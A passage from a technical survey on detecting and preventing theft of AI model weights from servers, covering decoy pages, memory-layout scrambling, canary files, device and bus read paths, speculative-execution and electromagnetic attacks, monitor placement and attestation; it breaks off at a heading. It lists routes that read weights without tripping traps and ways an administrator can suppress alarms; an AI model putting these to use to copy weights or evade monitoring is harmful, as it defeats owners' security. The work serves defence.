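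Alarms from sampled pages of real weights are harder to interpret than alarms from decoys, because a checkpoint or integrity check can skip decoys but has to read the real weights. The owner would have to match each alarm with an approved job. Code inside the exempt process can also read the weights without triggering an alarm. Protection keys can narrow this exemption, but accelerators have no documented equivalent, so sampling is better suited to copies of the weights in host memory.

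### Hiding the layout

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, scrambles the layout of accelerator memory to make it harder to reconstruct. It assumes that the serving machine's operating system, hypervisor, drivers and serving software are trustworthy, and that attackers work from outside that machine. These attackers can obtain raw bytes but not the records of where each tensor is stored. The threat model excludes attackers who can read the mapping from virtual to physical addresses, because they could undo the scrambling.

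CloakLM loads the layers in a random order and scatters their 2 MB pages across physical memory. It can scatter them again while the model runs. The inference program's virtual addresses stay the same, so the program doesn't need to change. CloakLM also fills the bus with harmless traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it. In one test, extracting 48 GB took more than eight minutes with this traffic, up from about 45 seconds.

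Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on models with 8 to 30 billion weights. It cut the share of measured virtual address ranges backed by contiguous physical pages from over 90% to below 3%. They then took raw memory dumps and tried to put the pages back in order, assuming that the attacker knew the model's architecture and checking each attempt against a known correct answer. In about eight hours, they could rebuild up to 11 GB of an unprotected model, but not even 64 MB of a protected one. A 64 MB section has 32 pages, which can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10^35 ways.

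This shows that trying different orders is hopeless, but an attacker might be able to tell from the numbers in two pages that they belong to the same matrix. The study didn't test how well that would work. In a separate test of bus snooping, the shuffled layer order reduced the accuracy of a reconstructed image classifier from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing. The researchers emulated the snooping in software instead of attaching a device to the bus.

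The extra bus traffic added 9 to 36 seconds to loading. Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in individual inference steps, and a shuffle took about 1.6 to 3 seconds. They describe the overall overhead as negligible with one shuffle every 1,000 steps, although a chart caption gives 1,500. At 50 steps a second, 1,000 steps take 20 seconds. If the server had to stop for 1.6 seconds during each shuffle, it would lose about 7% of its throughput. A busy service would therefore need to overlap most of the shuffle with other work, or shuffle less often. According to Jain and colleagues, a single shuffle at start-up is enough to disrupt a one-off memory dump.

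CloakLM protects mainly against outsiders whose reads wouldn't cause a page fault. It doesn't raise an alarm, and a tensor list is just as useful to someone who already has one. But its shuffled layers could help hide decoys from a program on the serving machine that doesn't have the list.

### Decoy files in storage

NVIDIA's canary files apply the decoy idea to stored models. They use Pickle, a Python file format that can run code when loaded. An engineer adds a few instructions to a working model file so that loading it also triggers a lookup of a hostname created for that canary. The security company Thinkst watches for these lookups and alerts the owner. The model otherwise works normally, so the person who loads it may not notice. Where possible, NVIDIA recommends safer formats such as safetensors, which don't run code when loaded.

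Copying the file doesn't trigger the alert. In NVIDIA's example, the engineer puts a canary in a private repository and the alert arrives months later. The thief could have taken the file at any time in between, and may have loaded it on a computer the owner has never seen. A decoy page in memory can raise an alarm during the read, while the copy may still be inside the data centre.

| | Decoy page in memory | Canary model file |
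|---|---|---|
| What triggers the alarm | A program reads the page | Someone loads the file |
| What an investigator learns | The time, address, process and usually the instruction | The time of loading and which canary it was, and so where the owner had put it |
| What remains unknown | Whether the program kept the data and where it sent it | When and how the file left storage |
| What the alarm depends on | The read must go through a guarded address | The file must run its code and reach the network |

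A canary alert points to a problem with access to a particular storage location, whereas a memory alarm points to a process on a particular server, which investigators can examine while it is still running. The memory alarm is weaker evidence of theft, though, because a faulty program can also touch a decoy. An alert from an unfamiliar computer means that a copy has probably left the owner's control.

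*Insight into Insiders and IT* describes how Salem and Stolfo hid a code in decoy documents, calculated from each document's contents with a secret key. Their sensor recalculates the code when a document is loaded into memory and raises an alarm if it matches the hidden one. An owner could mark decoy pages in a similar way and search disks and outgoing traffic for the mark. This might reveal a copy made without triggering a trap, but only if the copy included a decoy and the thief hadn't compressed or encrypted it.

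## Finding the reads that raise no trap

A decoy page detects a read only if the read goes through the page table that guards the page, and many components in a server can obtain the weights without using that table. A network card reads memory without running a program on the CPU, and a probe on a circuit board records whatever passes along the wire. An owner who relies on traps therefore needs to know every route to the weights and which check, if any, applies to each.

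### Drawing up an inventory

Starting from the places that hold the weights is easier than starting from the programs that should read them, because some readers aren't programs. The example model's weights are in the accelerators' memory, may remain in host memory, and cross the bus between the two during loading. The owner lists every component that can reach any of these places and notes what kind of address it uses, which hardware checks that address against a permission, whether a refused read leaves a record, and who can change the permission.

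When an ordinary program reads host memory, it uses a virtual address. The CPU checks the address against its page table and, if the read isn't allowed, raises a page fault, which the kernel handles. When a storage adapter reads the same memory, it uses a device address. The IOMMU checks that address and reports a forbidden read to the kernel, which logs it. If no hardware checks a component's reads against a permission, no trap can cover that component, and the owner has to protect the weights in some other way.

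*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists components that work below the operating system and can bypass many of its security controls. They include the server's start-up firmware, network cards, storage controllers and the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that administrators use to monitor and restart the server remotely. This controller can change start-up settings and install firmware, so even if it can't read the weights itself, it can change the conditions under which the kernel sets its traps. On x86 servers, part of the firmware also runs on the CPU with more privilege than the kernel and with its own view of memory, so the kernel's traps don't apply to it.

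The inventory should also cover the time after the model stops. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if nobody clears an accelerator's memory properly after a job, the next customer may find remnants of the job's data. Those pages now belong to the new customer's program, so it has permission to read them and no trap fires. The owner can prevent this by overwriting the weights before giving up the accelerator.

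### Device reads of host memory

The IOMMU does for devices roughly what a page table does for programs. Before a device reads a buffer in host memory, its driver calls the kernel to map the buffer. The kernel adds an entry to the IOMMU's tables and returns an address, which the driver passes to the device. When the device sends its request, the IOMMU identifies the device, looks up the address and checks the entry's read and write permissions. It then translates the address and lets the request through, or refuses it. *x86 IOMMU Support*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, adds that a well-behaved driver removes the entry after the transfer.

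After refusing a request, the IOMMU interrupts the CPU, and Linux logs the device, the address and the reason. In one of the refused reads shown in Red Hat's *Why message "DMAR:[fault reason 06] PTE Read access is not set" showing*, a support article, device 01:00.2 tried to read address E8000 without read permission. The log entry doesn't identify a process, because the hardware can identify only the device that sent the request. The entry often can't show which data the device would have reached either, because a refused address may not be mapped to physical memory.

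Two of the three reads in Red Hat's example were of address 0, which looks more like a driver fault than a theft. Ordinary computers sometimes log such messages with no noticeable effect, so an owner would have to learn what is normal for each server before treating the messages as alarms.

For an idle copy of the weights, the IOMMU has a clear advantage over the CPU's page tables. A device whose addresses the IOMMU translates can read only the memory that the kernel has mapped for it. Once the accelerators have fetched their shares and the kernel has removed the entries, such devices can read none of the example model's 244 million small pages. This requires no decoys and causes no extra faults during normal work. The protection may take effect after a short delay, because Linux often uses a "lazy mode" that saves time by leaving old entries in the IOMMU's cache for a while. A stricter mode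 clears them at once but slows down transfers.

However, the IOMMU reports only the reads it blocks. If the serving program, or anyone with kernel privileges, has the kernel map the weights for a network card, the card can read them any number of times without causing a fault. A monitor could detect this only by recording the mapping request, which comes from a program and includes an address and a size.

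Many AI servers may not have this protection. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026) is the manual for a technology that lets network cards and storage adapters read accelerator memory directly. The technology relies on every device using the same physical addresses, so the manual tells operators to turn off the IOMMU or put it in pass-through mode, which leaves addresses unchanged. Linux turns the IOMMU on by default, but a start-up option can disable it or select pass-through, according to AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)*. With the IOMMU off or in pass-through mode, a device that the host controls can generally read all of host memory, including a leftover copy of the weights.

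The owner therefore has to check the setting on every server, and again after each restart. If the service needs pass-through for speed, the simplest solution is to erase the host's copy once the accelerators have loaded the model. This also prevents other programs from reading that copy.

### Copy engines

The most important copy of the weights is in accelerator memory, and the accelerator's copy engine is probably the fastest way to move it to the host. A program gives the engine a source, a destination and a length. The engine reads the source through the accelerator's page table, or by physical address if the driver requests it, and writes the data to host memory.

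The CPU never loads from the transfer's source address, so its traps don't fire. AMD's accelerator watchpoints probably don't either, because they are designed for programs running on the compute units. The IOMMU checks the transfer at the host end, where it is a write to a buffer that the accelerator is allowed to write to. The IOMMU receives no information about where the data came from, so it can't distinguish weights from answers being sent to users.

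The kernel's driver can't easily log each copy, because programs usually send copy commands straight to the accelerator without calling the kernel. The remaining option is to use counters that measure traffic over PCI Express (PCIe), the bus that connects accelerators and other devices to the CPU. Both NVIDIA and AMD provide these counters. They can support the volume rule, although they don't record addresses or processes.

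How well this works depends on what the accelerators normally send back. Suppose that the server handles 64 requests at a time at 50 steps a second. If the accelerators choose each token themselves and return only a four-byte number for it, the server's normal output is

64 × 50 × 4 = 12,800 bytes per second

At that rate, one accelerator's share of the weights equals 113 days of output, so a bulk copy would be obvious. A thief who doubled the normal traffic would need about two and a half years to copy the whole model. But some serving software sends the CPU a score for every token in the vocabulary so that the CPU can choose the next one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per score, normal output rises to 640 MB per second, and the same share of the weights equals a little over three minutes of output. Moving users' caches to host memory also raises normal traffic. To keep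 the counters useful, an owner should therefore keep token selection and caches on the accelerator as much as possible.

A hardware firewall inside the accelerator can also block some reads. NVIDIA's data-centre chips have had a confidential mode since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. This mode sets aside a protected region of accelerator memory that the host can't read directly, and encrypts data that crosses the bus. Gu, Valdez and colleagues studied it on an H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). They had to reconstruct much of the design from patents, open-source drivers and their own experiments, because NVIDIA publishes few details and most of the software is closed. An owner would also find it hard to confirm that the firewall blocks every route.

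The confidential mode protects the weights from the host's operating system and hypervisor, but not from software inside the virtual machine that runs the model. That software holds the keys and can request a copy of the weights in usable form, so transfer counters remain useful in confidential mode. The firewall also doesn't replace an alarm, because NVIDIA doesn't appear to document any notice to the owner when the firewall refuses a read.

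### Network cards and neighbouring accelerators

With GPUDirect RDMA, a network card can read accelerator memory without the data first being copied to host memory. The accelerator exposes part of its memory to other devices through a range of PCIe addresses. A program first registers the region it wants to share, and NVIDIA's driver normally allows this only if the program's process owns the memory. NVIDIA's driver then gives a list of addresses to the network card's driver, which passes them to the card.

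Registration can take milliseconds, so NVIDIA recommends keeping regions registered after a transfer in case the program needs them again. Later transfers can then run without entering the kernel. A monitor in the driver could log the process, address and size at registration, but it would have no record of how often the card read the region afterwards. Registration is therefore the natural place to apply a reader rule. When a card serves users, it mainly needs access to caches and intermediate results, so a request to register the weights should match an approved job, such as a transfer of new weights during training.

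NVIDIA's status tool also shows how much of the window is in use. A sudden rise of 125 GB would be a strong reason to investigate, although the tool shows only the total, not which regions make it up. On accelerators with a small window, a program would have to register the weights in many pieces. The smallest window NVIDIA mentions, on an old generation of chips, is 256 MB, so registering one accelerator's share would take nearly 500 pieces. With a 16 GB window, it would take eight.

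The IOMMU may not check these reads even if it is on. According to *x86 IOMMU Support*, the IOMMU doesn't translate addresses in transfers between two devices. If the card and the accelerator connect to the same PCIe switch, the request can go directly between them without reaching the IOMMU. Settings called access control services determine whether the switch allows this or sends the request up towards the CPU first.

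NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Testing* lists the settings that servers with its Grace Blackwell chips need. One setting turns off request redirection in the part of the switch attached to the network card's direct interface, which opens the short route to the accelerator. A start-up option applies the settings, and a command-line tool checks them. A security team could run this tool after every restart to find unexpected changes. However, the settings control which devices can communicate, not which pages they can read, so they can't block reads of the weights while allowing reads of the caches.

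With direct reads, the card can send the weights to another server as it reads them, so reading and staging happen at the same time. A card that runs at 400 gigabits per second could move one accelerator's share of the weights in two and a half seconds. The owner can compare the byte counts on the card with those on the network switch, which runs on separate hardware and may have a different administrator.

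Accelerators can also read each other's memory. The example model's eight accelerators need fast links because they constantly exchange intermediate results. NVIDIA calls its links NVLink, and AMD calls its links XGMI. AMD states that its Instinct accelerators don't use PCIe for these transfers, so neither the IOMMU nor the PCIe switch settings apply to them.

The remaining check is the reading accelerator's page table, which must map its neighbour's memory. NVIDIA's standard function for setting up this mapping opens all of a program's ordinary allocations on the neighbouring accelerator. Newer functions let a program open only selected blocks, so the owner could share the exchange buffers but not the weights. A stray read of a neighbour's weights would then cause a fault. Counters on these links are less helpful than those on PCIe, because normal traffic between accelerators is heavy.

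### Speculative reads

Processors save time by running instructions before it is clear whether the program will need them or has permission to run them. If a load turns out to be forbidden, the processor discards the result. But on some processors, the discarded load can briefly obtain real data and leave traces in the caches. Another part of the attacker's program can then work out the data from small timing differences.

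van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues (2020), in *CacheOut*, used a flaw of this kind in Intel processors to recover the weights of a small neural network. The network had 376 weights and identified the language of a piece of text. An ordinary program without administrator rights, running on the same processor core, took 40 seconds on average to collect the data. It observed 98.4% of the weights, and its best guess was correct for 95.2%, which means that about 18 were wrong. With the two programs in separate virtual machines, collection took just over six minutes and the best guesses were 93.95% correct.

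The flaw leaked at most 2.85 KiB per second. At that rate, copying the example model would take almost 11 years, even if all its weights passed through the affected core. In practice they wouldn't, because accelerators don't use the CPU's caches to read their own memory. The key that decrypts the stored weights is a more realistic target because it is usually 16 or 32 bytes long. Van Schaik and colleagues recovered encryption keys from other programs, which took four to five minutes in one set-up.

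A guard page gives no warning of an attack like CacheOut, in which the attacking program never accesses the victim's page. The program instead picks up data the victim has just used as it moves through the processor's internal buffers. The victim had permission to read that data, so the processor raises no fault on the guarded page.

Other flaws affected guard pages more directly. On processors with the Foreshadow flaw, a speculative load could still read data from a guard page marked as absent if the data was in the nearest cache. Meltdown, also disclosed in 2018, let speculative loads read pages reserved for the kernel. Researchers have also used speculative reads to bypass protection keys on some Intel server processors.

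Linux now protects absent pages by storing a deliberately wrong physical address in their page-table entries. If a kernel modification adds guard pages without this protection, they could be easier to read than ordinary pages on older processors.

Intel has since dealt with the flaw behind CacheOut. In November 2019 it issued updates that let operating systems turn off a processor feature used in the attack, though only on chips made after 2018. This protection depended on a trustworthy operating system, because an administrator could turn the feature on again. Intel then announced an update for 9 June 2020 to fix the underlying leak. Researchers have continued to find similar problems, including Downfall, which a Google researcher disclosed in 2023 and affected some newer Intel chips. It is safer to assume that a few processors in a large fleet have a flaw that nobody has reported yet.

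The best substitutes for a trap are therefore to install security updates promptly and to keep untrusted programs away from the weights. If no untrusted program shares a core with the software that handles the weights or their key, an attack like CacheOut has nothing to read. An idle copy is also usually safer than one in use, because its data stays out of the processor's caches until a program reads it. But van Schaik and colleagues extracted data from an idle Intel enclave, a type of trusted execution environment.

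### Bus probes and electromagnetic leakage

A person with physical access to a server can observe its memory traffic without sending a read request. Gu and colleagues mention earlier studies that reconstructed neural networks from signals on memory and PCIe buses. This kind of observation involves no read of a forbidden address, because the only reads are the ones the model makes as it runs.

Encryption is the usual protection. Processors with confidential computing encrypt data on its way to the host's memory chips, and NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts the PCIe link. Gu and colleagues' test machine could run this mode with only one accelerator at a time, too few for the example model. The mode also encrypts the NVLink connections between GPUs on the newer Blackwell generation, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). CloakLM's shuffled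 memory layout would make unencrypted traffic harder to interpret, but still readable.

The weights are unencrypted inside the accelerator, but modern accelerators keep their memory chips in the same sealed package as the processor, which makes the connections between them hard to reach. Gu and colleagues do not study attacks on the opened package because NVIDIA's confidential mode does not aim to prevent them. They expect such attacks to be difficult and very likely to destroy the chip.

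An attacker can exploit electromagnetic leakage without opening the connections between chips. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights by holding a probe near two small NVIDIA Jetson computers while they ran an image classifier. Jetson computers are used in products such as cameras and drones. The researchers knew the model's architecture and had an identical device to practise on. They compared the measured signals with those expected for each possible value of a weight.

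| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each weight | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from the first two layers | 316, from the first layer |
| Most measurements needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect the measurements | 10 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight afterwards | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

These are small parts of the classifier, which had millions of parameters. Horvath and colleagues thought that recovering all of them would take more computing resources than they had, but that a well-funded company or state could do it. On the Orin Nano, the deeper layers were much harder to recover because the device combined four weights in each step, which left more than four billion possibilities to test. They avoided this problem on a separate test network, a single-layer counterpart to the image classifier, by choosing the inputs.

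The study gives no evidence that anyone could copy a frontier model this way. At five minutes per weight, the example model would take 9.5 million years of computing, or 9.5 years on a million machines in parallel. An H100 also has 132 processing blocks, compared with one and eight on the two Jetson devices. Horvath and colleagues discuss data-centre chips only in theory and expect to need more probes and more expensive equipment for them. The risk is greater for small models in products that customers can take home and open.

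Shielding reduces the signal, and extra electrical noise makes it harder to interpret. The serving software could also randomly reorder its multiplications, though this would make it somewhat slower. NVIDIA responded to the findings by advising users to prevent physical access. In a data centre this means locked racks, cameras and sensors that detect an opened case. These measures are still needed when encryption is used, because physical access can also undermine attestation.

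### Which reads each measure covers

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of model theft, separates defences that detect an attack from those that prevent it or make it less effective. Many substitutes for traps only prevent reads. Encryption, for example, can make a stolen copy of bus traffic useless, but the owner won't learn that someone attached a probe. The last column of the table shows which substitutes can raise an alarm.

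| Read | Check on the address | Would a CPU watchpoint or guard page detect it? | Substitute or addition | Can the substitute raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU program using a guarded address | CPU page table and debug registers | Yes | None needed | Not applicable |
| CPU program using another mapping of the same memory | The page table for that mapping | Only with a trap on that mapping too | Guard in the hypervisor's tables | Yes |
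| Firmware or hypervisor | Its own tables, if any | No | Memory encryption with keys it doesn't hold | No |
| Device reading host memory | IOMMU, if it is on and translating | No | IOMMU faults, records of mapping requests | Yes |
| Program on the accelerator's computing units | Accelerator page table | No | Accelerator watchpoints or guarded ranges | Yes |
| Accelerator's copy engine | Accelerator page table, or none for physical addresses | No | Transfer counters | Yes, above a set volume |
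| Network card reading accelerator memory | Driver's check at registration | No | Registration records, network counters, device firewall | Yes, except the firewall |
| Neighbouring accelerator | Page table of the accelerator that reads | No | Sharing only the exchange buffers | Yes, if the read causes a fault |
| Next customer's program reading remnants | Accelerator page table, which allows the read | No | Overwriting the weights first | No |
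| Speculative read | Permission check that takes effect too late, or none on the victim's page | No | Updates, no shared processor cores | No |
| Probe on a memory bus or PCIe link | None | No | Memory and link encryption, physical protection | Only from physical sensors |
| Electromagnetic measurement | None | No | Shielding, physical protection | Only from physical sensors |

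## Keeping the monitor out of the operator's control

Every "Yes" in that table holds only if the trap is still in place and its alarm reaches someone who will act on it. The operator (whoever administers the machine) can usually remove the trap or block the alarm, and often works for a different company from the owner of the weights. According to *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on private model serving, a provider that controls its service's hardware and software can read essentially all inference data unencrypted. A cloud company that hosts another firm's virtual machine can likewise examine that machine's memory. The paper is about users' data, but the weights are just as exposed. An owner with its own data centre still has to employ administrators, and a thief may recruit one or take over an administrator's account.

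An alarm about a read depends on the address mapping, the trap settings and the alarm path. The mapping determines whether the read goes through a guarded address. The settings determine whether the processor reacts to a match. The alarm path carries the handler's report to a person, often through a log file on the same server and a network card that the operator configures. Someone who controls any one of these three can keep a theft from being reported. For example, an administrator who can delete log entries can erase the record of a theft even if every trap worked.

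Owners can divide these powers between people. The draft Level 5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for two authorised people to approve sensitive commands, especially those involving the weights or their keys, and an owner could require the same approval for changes to the traps. The owner could also send alarms to a team with no accounts on the serving machines. But someone who takes over the kernel through a software flaw can act without approval.

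### Three conditions from 1972

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described what a mechanism like this has to achieve. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and worried that a user with permission to run programs would rewrite the operating system's controls. Anderson's panel proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every access to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that does the checking must meet three conditions:

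- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied these conditions to a commercial system, the Honeywell 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory by checking addresses against a register. However, it suspended this check during most of the operating system's work, including work on a user's behalf, so the system didn't always invoke the mechanism. Treating the operating system as part of the mechanism didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. Testers had also broken into it several times.

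A weight monitor in an ordinary Linux kernel has much the same problems. The CPU's traps don't apply to reads by devices or firmware, or to reads through a second mapping, and an administrator can load code that changes the traps. Linux also has tens of millions of lines of source code, although a given server uses only a small part.

Anderson's monitor was designed to stop a malicious user, and he relied on cleared staff, physical security and working hardware to deal with other threats. A weight monitor meant to catch the operator has a harder task, because it has to meet the same conditions against someone with far more power. Anderson's mechanism also refuses forbidden accesses, whereas a monitor that only reports them is useless if the report never arrives.

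### What silence proves

Anderson argued that if a team of hired attackers fails to break into a system, its security is still unknown, because the result depends so much on the team's skill. A monitor that has raised no alarm can be better evidence than a failed break-in, but only if the owner knows how often it detects a theft and the thief can't suppress the alarm.

Suppose that there is a 1% chance of a theft in a given year, and that the monitor detects 95% of thefts and never raises a false alarm. In 100,000 such years there would be 1,000 thefts, of which 50 would go undetected, and 99,000 years without a theft. The chance that a silent year contained a theft is therefore

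50 / (50 + 99,000) = 0.05%

The alarm's silence lowers the owner's estimate of the chance of theft by a factor of about 20. If the thief can always suppress the alarm, all 1,000 thefts are silent and the estimate stays at 1,000 / 100,000, or 1%.

Most cases fall somewhere in between. Let p be the chance of a theft, d the monitor's detection rate, and s the chance that the thief can suppress the alarm. A theft then stays silent with probability

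m = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)

and the chance of a theft after a silent year is

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

| Chance that the thief can suppress the alarm | Chance of theft after silence, 95% detection | Chance of theft after silence, 99.9% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.53% | 0.50% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

If the thief can't suppress the alarm, improving detection from 95% to 99.9% makes an undetected theft about 50 times less likely. If there is a 10% chance that the thief can suppress it, the same improvement lowers the risk of an undetected theft only from 0.15% to 0.10%. Adding more decoys would then achieve less than moving the monitor somewhere the thief is less likely to control.

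The value of s also depends on the thief. It may be close to zero for an ordinary program without administrator rights, but it is close to 100% if the thief is an administrator and the monitor runs in the kernel. A year without alerts can therefore be good evidence that no ordinary program copied the weights, but it is almost no evidence about whether an administrator did.

If a checkpointing tool normally triggers a log entry every week, a month without one suggests that the monitor has stopped working.

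### Five places for a monitor

The simplest place for a monitor is inside the serving program, where it has access to the tensor list and can use protection keys. Like those keys, though, a monitor there is better at catching mistakes than deliberate theft.

A monitor in the kernel can watch every process and identify the instruction behind each read. However, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on running models on machines with untrusted operators, warns that an administrator could disable or bypass a software-only isolation module by loading another module.

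A monitor in the hypervisor can use second-level page tables to guard against the guest's administrator, but it remains vulnerable to whoever runs the host. Some cloud companies try to restrict even their own staff. Amazon designed its Nitro virtualisation system to give its operators no access to customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group has reviewed that claim, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note. But a customer can't normally add traps to a cloud company's hypervisor. An owner that runs its own servers could meet Anderson's third condition by choosing a small hypervisor. In 2009, researchers completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, a kernel of fewer than 10,000 lines that can also run virtual machines, behaves as specified. Most commercial hypervisors are much larger.

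Accelerators have small management processors that run firmware. A monitor in that firmware would be close to the most important copy of the weights and could, in principle, record changes to the accelerator's page tables and commands to its copy engine. If the chip accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer, the server's administrator can't remove the monitor, but the owner also needs the manufacturer's help to install it.

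The remaining option is separate hardware, such as a card with its own processor, memory and network connection. The server's administrator may have no account on the card, so it can keep working after an attacker takes over the server.

| Place | Who can disarm it | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Same process | Other code in the process, the administrator, and whoever controls the hypervisor | Reads by the serving program's own code |
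| Kernel | The administrator, a program that exploits a kernel flaw, and whoever controls the hypervisor | Reads by any program through a guarded address, with the process and instruction |
| Hypervisor | Whoever runs the host | Reads by the guest's programs and kernel, but processes only with extra tracking |
| Device firmware | The manufacturer, and anyone who can install firmware that the chip accepts | Potentially, mappings and transfers of accelerator memory, but not CPU reads of host memory |
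| Separate hardware | The device's own administrator, and anyone who can physically reach it | The contents of host memory, and network traffic if it passes through the device, but usually not individual reads |

A monitor further from the serving program is harder for the operator to disarm, but usually has less information about who is reading the weights. An owner may therefore want two monitors, one in the kernel to identify readers and one elsewhere to check that the kernel's traps are still in place.

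### Monitors on separate hardware

Researchers have built external monitors since the early 2000s, mainly to detect rootkits, which alter a kernel to hide an attacker's presence. Copilot, which Nick Petroni and colleagues presented in 2004, was an add-in card with its own processor. It read the server's memory by DMA at regular intervals, calculated hashes (short fingerprints) of the kernel's code and of important tables of function addresses, and compared them with known good values. It reported any difference to a separate computer over its own connection. Copilot detected 12 real rootkits within 30 seconds of installation and slowed the server by less than 1%.

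Copilot can't detect someone copying weights, because reading memory doesn't change it. Snapshots from before and after a theft would be identical. Copilot also misses changes that appear and disappear between two snapshots.

Vigilare (2012) addressed short-lived changes. Hyungon Moon and colleagues built a circuit into an experimental chip to watch the memory bus continuously for writes to protected parts of the kernel. In their tests, Vigilare caught all the short-lived attacks without slowing the system. A version they built for comparison, which took snapshots instead, missed some of the attacks and slowed a memory benchmark by up to 10%.

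KI-Mon (2013), by some of the same researchers, extended the idea to parts of the kernel that change during normal operation. Its hardware detects writes to chosen addresses and checks whether the new value is expected. Only an unexpected value triggers a more thorough software check. A weight monitor could divide its work the same way, with hardware filtering out approved reads and software examining the rest.

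A bus monitor could in principle detect reads as well as writes, but like SafeMem, it couldn't identify the process making them or detect reads from the CPU's caches. Modern server processors contain their own memory controllers, so an add-in card can't observe the traffic between the CPU and its memory. Vigilare and KI-Mon were prototypes whose designers could change the chip, which the owner of a commercial server can't do. Anyone who controls address translation can also defeat a monitor that watches fixed physical addresses.

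NVIDIA announced a commercial descendant of Copilot, DOCA Argus, in April 2025. It runs on BlueField, a network card with its own processors and operating system, and examines the server's memory for signs of an attack without installing software on the server. NVIDIA claims that Argus detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than other tools that work without such software, and that it doesn't affect the server's performance. There appears to be no independent test of these claims. NVIDIA presents Argus as a way to detect attacks on AI servers, not as a record of who reads the weights.

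External monitors could still help by checking the traps for tampering. Page tables, handler code and the list of approved programs are in host memory, so a card could compare them with known good copies and report a decoy page that had become readable. It couldn't check watchpoints this way, because they are set in debug registers inside the processor, which a card can't read by DMA.

Reading the example model from host memory at 50 GB per second takes 20 seconds. If the guards on that copy were off for that long, a card that checked them every 30 seconds would have a two-thirds chance of detecting it. A card that checked every second would almost certainly detect it, provided it could still read the right memory. It might not be able to, because its DMA requests may pass through the IOMMU, which the server's kernel configures.

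### Giving control to attested code

With a trusted execution environment, the owner of the weights doesn't have to trust the machine's operator. The owner approves a particular piece of software, and the hardware proves that the machine is running it. The reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic uses this proof, called an attestation, to decide whether a machine may decrypt the weights.

1. As the environment starts, the hardware calculates hashes of its software.
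2. The environment creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware then signs a document that contains the hashes and the public key.
3. A key server checks the signature and compares the hashes with those the owner has approved.
4. If they match, the server encrypts the key for the weights with the environment's public key. Only that environment can decrypt it.

Hardware attestation can protect a monitor if the monitor's code and trap settings are part of the software that the hardware measures. An operator who removed the monitor would change the hashes, so the key server would not release the key and the model wouldn't start. On an ordinary server, the model would still start without the monitor.

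Hardware that keeps the operator out of a protected environment also keeps out the host's monitor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the loss of debugging features, including breakpoints, traces and counters, as one of the defining properties of such an environment. A monitor on an external card has the same problem, because it gets encrypted data or nothing when it tries to read the protected memory. If an attacker exploited a flaw in the serving software and read the weights from inside, neither the host nor the card would record the read. Running the environment in debug mode would give both monitors access again, but it would also give the operator access.

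The monitor therefore has to run inside the environment. If that environment is a whole virtual machine, its kernel has its own page tables and fault handler, so guard pages should work much as before. Watchpoints may not, because on some AMD processors they depend on a feature that the hypervisor has to turn on. The monitor also adds code, and the code inside the environment has to stay small. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend removing every unnecessary library, because each one could contain a flaw that exposes the weights.

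The monitor's alarms still travel through the operator's network. Encryption and signatures stop the operator from reading or forging them, but not from blocking them. The monitor could, for example, send the owner a signed message every minute. If the operator cut the connection, the missing messages would alert the owner that something was wrong, without showing the cause.

Attestation hashes also describe only the software that started, so they stay the same if an attacker later takes control of it through a flaw. Thiergart and colleagues ask for repeated checks with a log that reveals tampering, but hashing the same code again wouldn't show that someone had misused it.

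#### The key server

Whoever controls the key server gains much of the power that the operator loses. In one scenario from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the owner keeps the encrypted weights and their key with the same cloud company, and an attacker takes over the owner's administrator account. The attacker can then decrypt the weights by making a simple change to the access policy, without touching the protected environment. If the owner retires a version of the environment because of a security flaw but forgets to withdraw its access, an attacker can also restart that version and exploit the flaw.

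For models that need Level 4 or 5, RAND recommends generating and storing the key inside the trusted environment. The white paper also advises owners to log every use of the key and, for particularly dangerous models, suggests keeping the key server offline until someone needs to load the model. On a server that runs for weeks without a restart, key requests are rare enough to match each one with an approved job. The log is on another machine, so the serving machine's operator can't edit it. However, the log records only decryption, so a thief who reads weights already in memory leaves no entry.

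#### Anthropic's trusted loader

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a system along these lines that the company was developing. Most of the serving software runs outside the trusted area, where engineers can change it often. A small loader in a separate virtual machine decrypts the weights, sends them to the accelerator and passes requests between the accelerator and the serving software. To the rest of the software, the loader looks like an accelerator. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which requires several engineers to review the code.

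This design comes close to Anderson's conditions. The loader is small, other software can reach the accelerator only through it, and attestation shows whether someone has replaced the loader. The loader would also be a natural place for a monitor, since it could count the bytes leaving the accelerator and record which programs requested them. Anthropic mentions a limit on outgoing data as a possible addition, but not a memory alarm.

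The design still relies on the operator. In June 2025, the features needed to share encrypted host memory with an accelerator weren't well established, so Anthropic planned to depend on its computing providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. The system would then not protect against a provider's employee who controlled the hypervisor. Anthropic called the work an early sketch and did not commit to using it in a product.

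### What accelerators still lack

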